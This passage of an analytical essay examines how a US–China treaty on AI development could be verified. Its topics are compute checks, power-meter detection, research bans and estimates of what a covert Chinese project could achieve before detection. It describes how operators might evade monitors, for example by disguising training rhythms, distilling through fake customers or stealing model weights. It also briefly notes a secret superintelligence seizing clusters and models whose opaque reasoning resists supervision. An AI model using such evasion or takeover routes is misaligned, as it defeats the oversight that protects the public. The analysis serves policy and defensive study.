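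Recomputation requires the code, data and parameters that a developer most wants to hide from a rival. It would therefore have to happen on a small cluster that both governments had examined and sealed, and that reported only whether the results matched. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". The chips are affordable. A thousand H100s, a hundredth of the number at the example site, would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. Convincing both sides that nothing leaks is harder. If a hidden channel leaked only 1,000 bits a second, stealing V3's 671 billion parameters as 8-bit numbers would take about 170 years, but a page describing a new training method would get out in half a minute.

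Cryptography might remove the need for a shared cluster. With a zero-knowledge proof, an operator could show that a declared model produced a given output without revealing the model. Making these proofs takes a great deal of computing, over a million times as much as the original calculation in one small test. But an operator would have to prove only a tiny random sample of outputs, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that some of the work needs doing only once for a model whose parameters do not change.

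Matching results do not prove that the work was innocent. Baker and colleagues list recognising code and data designed to pass a partial check while doing something else as an open problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a related gap, in which an operator could bring in undeclared compute disguised as training data. If a secret model had written the training text, inspectors could reproduce every step of the declared run and find nothing wrong. Such distillation could also run the other way, with a permitted data centre writing millions of answers for customers who did not exist and a small hidden cluster training on them.

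### Cables, memory and missing hours

Network taps would give inspectors evidence independent of the operator's records. Training sends far more data between groups of chips than answering questions does. A tap copies the traffic, and a secure device compares it with the declared work. The traffic contains users' messages and pieces of the model, so both governments would have to vet the device. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reported in November 2026 that no published design could hash the data as it passed through the network.

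Inspectors could limit the traffic instead of reading it. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and an outside connection only fast enough for text. They think this needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. At the chip speed the drafters use, a group of 128 H100s would need about 25 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP alone, though it could exceed the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in three months.

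A cheat would try to train one model across the groups. If each group could send 10 megabytes a second, sending one 8-bit correction for a model the size of V3 would take almost 19 hours. Covenant-72B's developers compressed their corrections 146-fold compared with 32-bit numbers, which would cut the time to half an hour. If the groups trained for five minutes between exchanges, their chips would be idle about 86 percent of the time. Even so, 100,000 chips working 14 percent of the time could perform 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in four months. Nobody has shown that such training works with the roughly 800 groups it would involve. The bandwidth limit would stop most cheats at a small site, but a large site would need other checks as well.

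One of those checks is a memory wipe. A chip used for secret training has to store the changing model somewhere. An inspector could fill a rack's entire memory with random numbers and ask for them back. If the rack returned every number, it had no room for anything else, and the operator could then reload only approved models. The test would not show what the memory held before. Repeating it would strengthen the traffic limit, because a rack would lose any training progress it could not send out before the next wipe.

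Early results are poor. A first trial reportedly took about a day to wipe one rack and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. At that speed, a rack wiped daily would have no time left for work. Keeping storage drives out of the racks might cut the time to under an hour.

An operator can report its work accurately and still have time to cheat. Suppose it reports that a permitted run kept 10,000 chips busy for a month, and recomputation confirms every sampled block. If better software could have finished the job in ten days, the chips could have been used for something else for the other twenty. As V3 showed, the gap between reported and possible work can be almost threefold. Inspectors therefore have to work out how fast the declared job could have run, then check that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting, and they list estimating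 the best achievable speed as an unsolved problem. At a site with 100,000 chips, a tenth of capacity is enough to matter, and the error in today's estimates could easily exceed that.

Inspectors could use a power meter to detect training, because chips cannot compute without drawing current. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rise and fall in a site's power use that occurs when chips train together, pausing about once a second to exchange results. Chips answering questions do not follow a shared rhythm. An ordinary meter that takes two readings a second is fast enough to detect the pattern, and inspectors could clamp it to a cable outside the operator's control.

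Kimpson and colleagues ran their detector on simulated power data. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96 percent of runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 percent of the honest ones. At that rate an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day, so they also tested whole days of recording. They tried eight disguises, and only one worked, which was to make the amount of work vary wildly from step to step. It hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but over a day the detector still caught at least 87 percent of the runs, with one false alarm in a thousand. In small training tests, the disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 percent, which would stretch a four-month run to between eight and fifteen months.

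The detector might do worse in the example above than it did at the simulated site. The simulated site's main job took nine-tenths of the AI load, whereas a cheat who used a tenth of the chips would leave a much fainter rhythm. Inspectors might need a meter on every rack. The detector also responds to any regular cycle, so it is most useful at sites that have declared no training.

### What is ready

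Early versions of some of this equipment now exist. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with the *DiFR* method on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has a stake in the field's success, but it is a good sign that the team trying to defeat the checks controls the test plan.

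| Check | What it could expose | Furthest stage by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed records | Little, if inspectors see only hashes and totals | Some security features in current chips, too weak to stop a state |
| Recomputation | Code, data and parameters, if the shared cluster leaks | Pilot on one rack |
| Network taps | Users' messages and parts of the model | Pilot on the same rack |
| Traffic limits | Nothing | Design based on existing equipment |
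| Memory wipes | Nothing | Early trials |
| Power meters | A rough timetable of the site's work | Simulation |

Published estimates cover development time better than cost. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips, but they expect most methods to need years of research. The MIRI drafters use an estimate of two to five years for built-in mechanisms that could withstand attacks by a state, plus one or two more to retrofit chips that inspectors are already tracking. The Institute for Progress (IFP), whose chip figures Feith cited, wants the US government to speed up this work with a verification consortium, shared test hardware and one fully verifiable data centre.

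A treaty signed sooner would rely on human inspectors. The MIRI draft would put inspectors and tamper-proof cameras in declared sites from the start. Continuous monitoring is normal in other industries. Two resident inspectors work at every American commercial nuclear plant, and the IAEA operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world. If the checks still left doubt, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

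Cheating inside a declared site is a smaller threat than hidden compute, mainly because inspectors can switch the site off. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that known facilities remain controllable even if dangerous training needs fewer and fewer chips, because inspectors can monitor each chip or cut the power to all of them. Better workload checks mainly let countries keep using the chips safely, which makes a treaty easier to accept. Switching off a commercial data centre because there is no good test would cost its customers a great deal.

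Two kinds of site would cause problems for this arrangement. The draft allows military and intelligence sites more automated checks and less physical access, which other parties may think unfair. At sites that run existing models, a model could be doing forbidden research for its users. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check how people use an existing one. They judged that models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for such research to matter much. But AI is contributing a growing share of the difficult work on OpenAI's Codex, which suggests that this judgement will not hold for long.

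### Banning research

Even perfect accounting for chips would not answer the sceptics' objection about algorithms. The MIRI draft tries to answer it by making the research illegal. It restricts four kinds:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training outside monitored sites or evading the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
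- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the treaty body would sort this work into banned research and controlled research, which could continue under monitoring. Governments would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

The drafters dislike restricting research but fear sudden jumps in algorithmic efficiency. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell steadily, governments would have time to lower the limit. But by the estimate they cite, the Transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress.

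US nuclear law is a precedent for treating knowledge this way. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private company. Courts have not settled whether this violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. A similar law for AI would cover work that thousands of private researchers now do openly.

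To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in organisations whose projects resemble banned research. A researcher's own government could send someone to sit in on the interview, which would discourage misconduct by the interviewer but also make the researcher less candid. Governments could also pay researchers to work on peaceful projects, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists.

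Whether this is practical depends on how many people inspectors would have to follow. The contributor lists for six major models add up to about 2,700 names, and Scher and colleagues estimate from them that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff. David Luan, then the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute to develop a frontier model. Two governments could keep track of groups that small. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. The drafters concede that a few researchers with common hardware could pursue a different approach to AI without being noticed.

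### An idea in one person's head

Inspectors cannot detect an idea that a researcher has at home. But the idea weakens a compute limit only after someone has shown that it works and used it to train a model, and both steps need chips.

Showing that a new method works often takes the most compute, because small tests can mislead. Under a strict treaty, a team that needed a large experiment would have to run it at a declared site, where inspectors could read the code, or risk discovery at a hidden one. The MIRI draft would also restrict permitted runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP at declared sites to approved methods, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done banned research.

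Small tests would escape these checks, because the draft doesn't require reports of runs up to 10²² FLOP. A patient team could test hundreds of ideas on scattered machines and keep those whose advantage grew with scale. I think the ban would slow a covert research programme considerably, mostly by cutting its researchers off from colleagues, conferences and large experiments, but inspectors could never certify that no such programme existed.

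A defector could describe how a company chose its training data but could not memorise the data itself. V3's training text, at roughly four characters a token, would fill about 60 terabytes. If Ho is right that much of the recent progress comes from better data, a thief would have to copy files, which leaves more evidence than a conversation. A good method for collecting the data would still be valuable to anyone with a copy of the web and enough time.

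### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's proposal to put independent evaluators inside AI companies is milder than a ban. An evaluator who works there every day can ask follow-up questions, notice unexplained experiments and compare what managers say with what engineers are doing.

METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI, has sought information both by questioning companies and by placing an employee inside one. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, published by Planned Obsolescence, a METR staff member describes preparing a public report on whether people could lose control of AI at the leading companies. METR had to justify each question in advance by linking it to that risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss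 them, because the companies could remove anything they wanted before publication. The employee METR placed inside a company spent three weeks testing the company's safeguards and could not tell even his manager what he had found.

These companies had volunteered, but a state hiding a project would choose which offices the evaluators saw and could put the team doing forbidden work in another building. Evaluators would still make it harder to use a declared laboratory as cover, particularly if they could match each large experiment to the chip-hours in the site's records. They would find it much harder to learn about an undeclared laboratory.

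Inspections would also leak secrets. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes in its *AI 2040 transparency plan* that people who regularly enter and leave an AI data centre will report most of its algorithms to their governments. American companies would have to accept that Chinese evaluators were learning their methods, and vice versa.

### Publishing the research

The transparency plan is part of Plan A, the project's July 2026 proposal for a US–China agreement to slow and jointly regulate AI development. Its response to these leaks is to stop depending on secrecy. Plan A would limit how fast developers find new algorithms and let AI advance mainly through more compute, which both governments can count. The research that continued would be made public almost immediately.

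AI development would take place in special data centres where American and Chinese auditors monitored every company. Anyone could request material from a database of code and records of AI systems' reasoning. Outsiders could also rent chips in the data centres and run their own experiments on the newest models. The models' parameters and some of the training data would stay inside. To protect them, the plan would limit all outgoing data to about a megabyte a second and publish a copy of everything that left.

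At that speed, sending out V3's parameters would take about eight days, so the limit protects them only if somebody notices the theft in the public copy. Sending out V3's training text would take almost two years. A short description of an algorithm would take a fraction of a second, so the plan does not try to keep algorithms in.

The plan's supporters expect openness to make cheating harder inside declared sites. A company might mislead a few overworked auditors, but it could not predict which analyses thousands of outsiders would run on its records. It would also gain less from a risky method, because its competitors would have it at once. The project gives the example of models that reason in internal numbers instead of readable text and would be harder to supervise. Each company now has a reason to develop such models before its rivals do.

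Critics worry most about what a covert effort would gain. The project roughly guesses that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak if companies published nearly everything, 47 percent if auditors released edited reports and researchers could go home, and 14 percent if researchers stayed permanently inside the data centre. Its members are not security experts and say they would welcome forecasts from people who are.

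If these figures are roughly right, publication would add less danger than it seems to, because so much would leak anyway. Suppose declared laboratories improved efficiency tenfold in equal steps, and a covert project learned the stated share of those steps under each policy. The project would gain a factor of 4.7 under full publication, 3 under edited reports and 1.4 if the researchers could not leave. Publication would then let it train the same model with about two-thirds of the compute it would need under edited reports. Publication looks much worse when compared with confinement, but few good researchers would agree to live in a data centre for years.

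The AI Futures Project accepts this drawback because it worries more about badly informed regulation than about covert projects. Its reasoning is weaker for a government that mainly fears a Chinese violation, because that government would give up part of its lead up front for a benefit that depends on China publishing everything too. Planned Obsolescence supports the idea but expects companies to fight it, since it would wipe out very valuable intellectual property. Publication could also make companies avoid safety research that might embarrass them.

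Neither a ban nor publication deals with small groups that find a new kind of AI needing little compute. In a discussion thread titled *AI 2040 Plan A*, one critic objected that Plan A largely ignores this possibility. A commenter replied, without giving a source, that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. That is close to the 88 percent that Gundlach and colleagues credited to two changes whose benefits grow with scale, but past progress within one approach is weak evidence about a different one.

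Publishing research on algorithms has one advantage over banning it. Under a ban, inspectors may not know how little compute a dangerous model now needs, and they might keep looking for clusters of 10,000 chips when 1,000 would be enough. If the best declared methods are public, a covert project can use them, but both governments also know how small a cluster to look for and how low to set the limit.

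## What could a covert project achieve before it was found?

A covert project only has to stay hidden until it has built something dangerous. Whether verification works therefore depends on how long that would take and how quickly the other side could find the project and respond. How long the project would need is harder to estimate, because it depends on AI systems that nobody has built yet.

The AI Futures Project made the most detailed public attempt to answer this question in a supplement to *AI 2040*, its July 2026 scenario that lays out Plan A year by year. In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The supplement covers how many chips China could hide and how far a covert project would get with them.

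### How many chips could China hide?

The supplement's main estimate is that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal and did it competently, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100e, before any allowance for the chance that someone detects the project. A reader quoted this estimate in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of open research questions.

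The estimate also assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. A year before a deal there would be no treaty inspectors, so the United States would have to rely on its own intelligence. IFP recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's help. If they don't, the United States would enter the deal with a count of China's chips as uncertain as today's.

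Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives a simpler version of the estimate. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, contributed some of the scenario's text and has recommended grants to organisations that build verification technology, so he is a sympathetic source. He writes that most AI chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and that investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. He says the group expects to find 98.5 percent of chips this way.

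He describes this as 98.5 percent of "existing chips" in one place and 98.5 percent of China's in another. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, so the remaining 1.5 percent would be 3 million under the first description. Under the second, it would be only 300,000 if China owned a tenth of the world's chips.

The first reading is probably right, because the supplement's range is a share of the world's compute and its upper end almost matches Alexander's figure. The percentage would then be China's hidden chips as a share of the world's total. On the same assumption about China's share, 3 million hidden chips would be 15 percent of China's chips. The United States could then be confident of having located about 85 percent of them, which is much less reassuring than 98.5 percent.

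Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, give a similar-looking figure of about 99 percent for the share of AI compute in large data centres that governments could declare. That is the share when nobody is hiding chips, and a government preparing to cheat would move some of them out.

### Does the range fit what smugglers have already done?

Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e of chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Those chips would be 0.15 to 0.8 percent of the scenario's world total in 2029, which is within the supplement's range. The scenario's covert project has about 500,000 H100e, a third of the supplement's median and less than Epoch AI's median of 660,000.

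The comparison would look worse if smuggling continued. Smuggled chips were about 3 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If they kept that share until 2029, they would total about 6 million H100e, twice as many as under Alexander's 1.5 percent. China could also divert chips from its own factories. The supplement's range is therefore plausible only if the United States enforces its export controls much better than it has so far.

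But China could not simply hide every smuggled chip. Many probably serve ordinary companies, and the government would have to take them from owners whose staff and customers would notice. Half a million H100e would have been about a quarter of all the AI compute in China at the end of 2025. Buying that much at 2025 prices would cost around $16 billion, more than the $10 billion that Amodei thought China would struggle to hide. By these measures, diverting 100,000 chips looks feasible, but diverting several million would require a great many people to keep quiet.

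### A frontier run in a month

Suppose that China succeeded in hiding 500,000 H100e and that its chips reached 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed in training, slightly better than DeepSeek managed with V3. Together they would perform:

500,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second

The largest training run with a public compute estimate as of September 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The hidden chips could do a run of that size in about 29 days.

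Some practical difficulties would lengthen the run. If China spread the chips over many sites and lost 30 percent of their speed to slow links, it would take about 41 days. With H100s, the sites would need about 650 MW in total, so China would need about 65 of them to keep each one below the 10 MW that satellites can reliably detect. With chips three years newer, it would need only about 16 sites. In the scenario, China builds its covert site under a hydroelectric dam, which would at least solve the power problem.

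The final run is also only part of the work. If the project used ten times as much compute on experiments and failed attempts as on that run, the whole effort would take about ten and a half months. A team copying a known method would need fewer experiments than the developer who invented it.

A hidden stock of this size could repeat the largest training run of mid-2025 within a year or so, which is the best short argument against the claim that covert projects are too small to matter. How much it matters depends on the treaty. MIRI's draft treaty is meant to keep AI below the level at which it becomes dangerous, and the hidden chips would pass its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour and a half. Under that treaty, repeating the 2025 frontier would give China a model denied to everyone else.

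Under Plan A, a covert project would gain little from the same run, because lawful developers would by then have stronger models and be selling access to them. The AI Futures Project made this point in its replies to readers. It thought 100,000 hidden chips would bring no great geostrategic advantage under Plan A but might under an indefinite halt. By 2040 under a halt, after ten years of slow progress on algorithms, such a project might be a few years away from automating AI research, while everyone else would have made no progress.

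### Why the authors expect a decade

The AI Futures Project is more concerned with how long a covert project would take to reach superintelligence. One reader worked out that the scenario's covert project would get there around 2044, whereas an unrestrained race would have taken only about a year from the start of the pause in 2030. The reader asked why the covert project would need more than ten years to do a year's work. The group answered that compute is a key driver of progress. In an unrestrained race, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research, 200 times as much compute as the covert project had.

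The rest of the answer is an estimate of what less compute does to the speed of research. The group's best guess is that cutting research compute tenfold would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, go 6 times slower. The 80 percent interval is 3.5 to 8. The time a covert project needs can then be written as:

time needed = time an unrestrained leader would need × slowdown

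If every further tenfold cut in compute slows a project by the same factor, a project with a hundredth of the leader's compute would be 36 times slower (6 × 6), with a range of 12 to 64. The group has a fuller model, but this rule is enough to show which assumptions matter.

The result depends heavily on who counts as the leader. Measured against all the world's research chips, the covert project would be about 60 times slower, and a year's work would take it six decades. That is the wrong comparison, because rival companies in a race repeat much of each other's work. If the leading developer would have had 20 million H100e for research, the delay looks like this:

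| Hidden stock (H100e) | Share of world total | Time for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to do one year of the leader's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1 percent | 73 days | 36 years (12 to 64) |
| 500,000 | 0.25 percent | 29 days | 18 years (7 to 28) |
| 1.5 million | 0.75 percent | 10 days | 7.5 years (4 to 10) |
| 2.8 million | 1.4 percent | 5 days | 4.6 years (3 to 6) |

The ranges in the last column reflect only the uncertainty about the slowdown. The second row agrees with the authors' expectation of a decade or more, and the other rows show how much that figure depends on the size of the hidden stock. Alexander also gives a decade for a hidden stock of 1.5 percent, but by this rule a project of that size would need four to five years, about half the time Plan A is meant to provide.

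The AI Futures Project wrote that many of its team members had different intuitions about covert projects during the writing, and that it continued to have "substantial uncertainty". It said one of the main open questions was how much reduced compute would slow progress, and that most of the doubt came from uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve today.

### What could shorten the decade

In the table, the covert project still has to do work that would take an unrestrained leader a full year. Stealing a model could remove most of that work. Suppose spies copied the parameters of a lawful model so advanced that the leader would need only one more month to reach superintelligence. A covert project working 18 times slower than the leader would then need 18 months instead of 18 years.

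Plan A relies on guarded data centres to prevent this. Astral Codex Ten says that stealing a model over their restricted connections would take decades. At the limit of a megabyte a second in the group's transparency plan, V3's parameters could be copied out in eight days, and only a model roughly a thousand times its size would take decades. Guards would also have to search everyone leaving the building for storage drives. In the scenario, the governments become confident in these protections by January 2030. The AI Futures Project says that this date is not essential, since the governments could stay paused for longer, but that the plan does depend somewhat on them eventually agreeing on whether theft is possible. It also wants better ways to limit what a covert project could gain by distillation.

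Leaked algorithms would also help a covert project. The group argues that ideas spread to secret projects while chips don't, so Plan A has lawful developers advance mainly by adding compute. If regulators failed to slow algorithmic progress, the advantage from extra chips would shrink. One commenter doubted that regulators could slow it by more than a factor of two, and expected companies that skirted the rules to get ahead. Another reported that a member of the group had conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation, because publication alone would not deter enough research.

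A shortage of chips for experiments would not stop the covert team from rediscovering methods that the treaty had banned. Half a million H100s could run a thousand experiments of 500 chips each at the same time. The evidence that good ideas need large tests is a reason to expect little progress from small hidden clusters, but not from a hidden stock of this size.

Once AI systems can do research themselves, the hidden chips could run AI researchers as well as train models. A reader of the AI Futures Project noted that, on a common rough estimate, a human brain does about as much computation as one H100. By that estimate, the supplement's median stock of hidden chips could run the equivalent of at least 1.5 million people. Nobody knows whether AI will ever use chips as efficiently as a brain uses neurons, and the AI researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. The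 lawful sector could run more than a hundred times as many, but Plan A's rules would keep most of them off the research that leads to superintelligence, while a covert project could assign all of its AI researchers to that work.

### The odds of finding it

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because they have reliable lie detectors and can let an AI audit secret records without exposing the contents. The supplement lists these "AI silver bullets" as one of its methods of detection. They would be extremely useful, but neither exists yet in a form that a treaty could depend on. Even without them, the group thought that a project with 500,000 H100e would very likely be detected, though it was less sure. One commenter, who was less worried about covert projects, put the chance that spies would discover one at more than 70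 percent.

No single method has to be good if several of them work independently. Suppose that in any year, chip records have a 20 percent chance of exposing the project, informants 20 percent, foreign intelligence 15 percent, and satellite images and power readings 10 percent. The chance that all of them miss it is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9 ≈ 0.49

So investigators would have about a 51 percent chance of finding the project each year. At that rate, they would have a 21 percent chance of finding it within four months and a more than 99.9 percent chance within ten years, so they would probably miss a quick project but almost certainly find a slow one. The rates behind these figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values.

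However, the methods would probably not fail independently. A state with an informant inside the inspection body could learn about every inquiry and evade them all. If there were a one in four chance of such a failure, the chance of finding the project would never exceed 75 percent, however long it ran.

A warning is useful only if governments have time to act on it. The next table counts time from when the state begins diverting chips, a year before the project starts work, and allows six months for governments to confirm the finding and act.

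| What the project is doing | Work after the diversion | Found in time, if the methods fail independently | Found in time, with a one in four chance that all fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the largest run of 2025 | 1 month | 34 percent | 26 percent |
| Finishing a stolen, nearly complete model | 18 months | 76 percent | 57 percent |
| Doing a year of the leader's work with 1.5 million H100e | 7.5 years | Over 99 percent | 75 percent |

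The top row is probably too generous, because most of its seven useful months come before the treaty's inspectors arrive.

Finding the project also has to mean more than suspecting it. The supplement asks how much China could take without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, but several weak clues can add up to a strong case long before one of them is proof. Suppose American officials begin with a 10 percent suspicion, or odds of 1 to 9. They find a gap in the chip records that is 4 times as likely if China is cheating, a guarded new site that is twice as likely, and a group of engineers who have stopped publishing, which is 3 times as likely. If the clues are independent, the odds become:

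(1 ÷ 9) × 4 × 2 × 3 ≈ 2.7

That is a probability of about 73 percent, which would justify an urgent demand for an inspection. But if governments made an accusation in every case this strong, more than a quarter of their accusations would be false. Officials would also disagree about numbers like "4 times as likely", and those who wanted the deal to survive would have a reason to choose smaller ones.

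A long project would have to replace hardware as it fails. One commenter thought that most GPUs break after about five years of use. If that is right, a stock of 500,000 would need around 100,000 new chips a year, and each delivery would be another chance for chip accounting to detect the project. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, the same stock would need only about 2,250 new chips a year, and so few deliveries. The replacement rate matters most for slow projects, which would already be likely to fail.

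### If the lawful chips change sides

Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could speed up its own development, objects to a different part of the model. Plan A encourages lawful developers to build far more data centres but forbids them to use the chips for the research that would lead most directly to superintelligence. He calls this extra compute "dry tinder" because governments could turn it to forbidden research almost at once if the agreement collapsed. Working together, the 100 million H100e that the scenario allocates to AI research in 2029 could complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about three and a half hours, which would give the other side less warning than any covert project would.

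The plan would make the lawful chips easy to destroy. New American data centres would be built in places like Mongolia, within China's reach, so that a government that broke the agreement would expect to lose its best computers. This may deter a government from leaving openly, but one commenter argued that real violators would cheat quietly, at a level too low to provoke an attack. The United States considered a preventive war against the Soviet nuclear programme but never fought one.

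Davidson's criticism could also lead to a different treaty that limits the supply of chips but not algorithms. The AI Futures Project lists this among the variants it would like someone to work out, and says it would be easier to enforce than its own version. But it would also shrink the lawful side's lead over a cheat. If the leading developer had 2 million H100e instead of 20 million, a covert project with 500,000 would have a quarter of the leader's compute and, by the earlier rule, would move about a third as fast.

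One reader of the AI Futures Project thought a smaller lawful sector would still be safer. A secret superintelligence in Plan A's world could take over enormous computing clusters and an economy full of robots. Without them, it would first have to build factories, which other governments could see and bomb. This is a fair point about what happens after a covert project succeeds, but a government would prefer to rely on the project failing.

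### What each side has to believe

A sceptic could argue that China could hide several hundred thousand chips, and that it wouldn't need 3 million if it stole a model close to superintelligence or if algorithms improved so much that the hidden chips could do the remaining work in a year or two. The sceptic must also believe that investigators would miss the project during that time, or that governments would hesitate over the evidence until it was too late. Alternatively, the sceptic can accept all the model's conclusions about covert projects but expect the agreement to collapse, in which case the danger comes from the lawful chips.

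A supporter of the deal must believe that governments can keep the hidden stock to a few hundred thousand H100e or less, which requires stricter enforcement before the deal than the United States has managed so far. Reliable checks must also cover declared chips, or a cheat would not need to hide any. Harack and colleagues think such checks are possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. The supporter must also believe that nobody can steal the most advanced models, that regulation keeps algorithms from improving too fast, and that both governments would act on strong but incomplete evidence.

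Of these beliefs, the one about theft deserves the most doubt, because a covert project would take 18 months with a stolen model and a decade without one. Negotiators could reduce the effect of theft by pausing lawful development earlier, so that a thief would get a weaker model and have more work left to do. Plan A would let lawful laboratories continue until their models matched the best human experts, which is when a stolen copy would be most useful.
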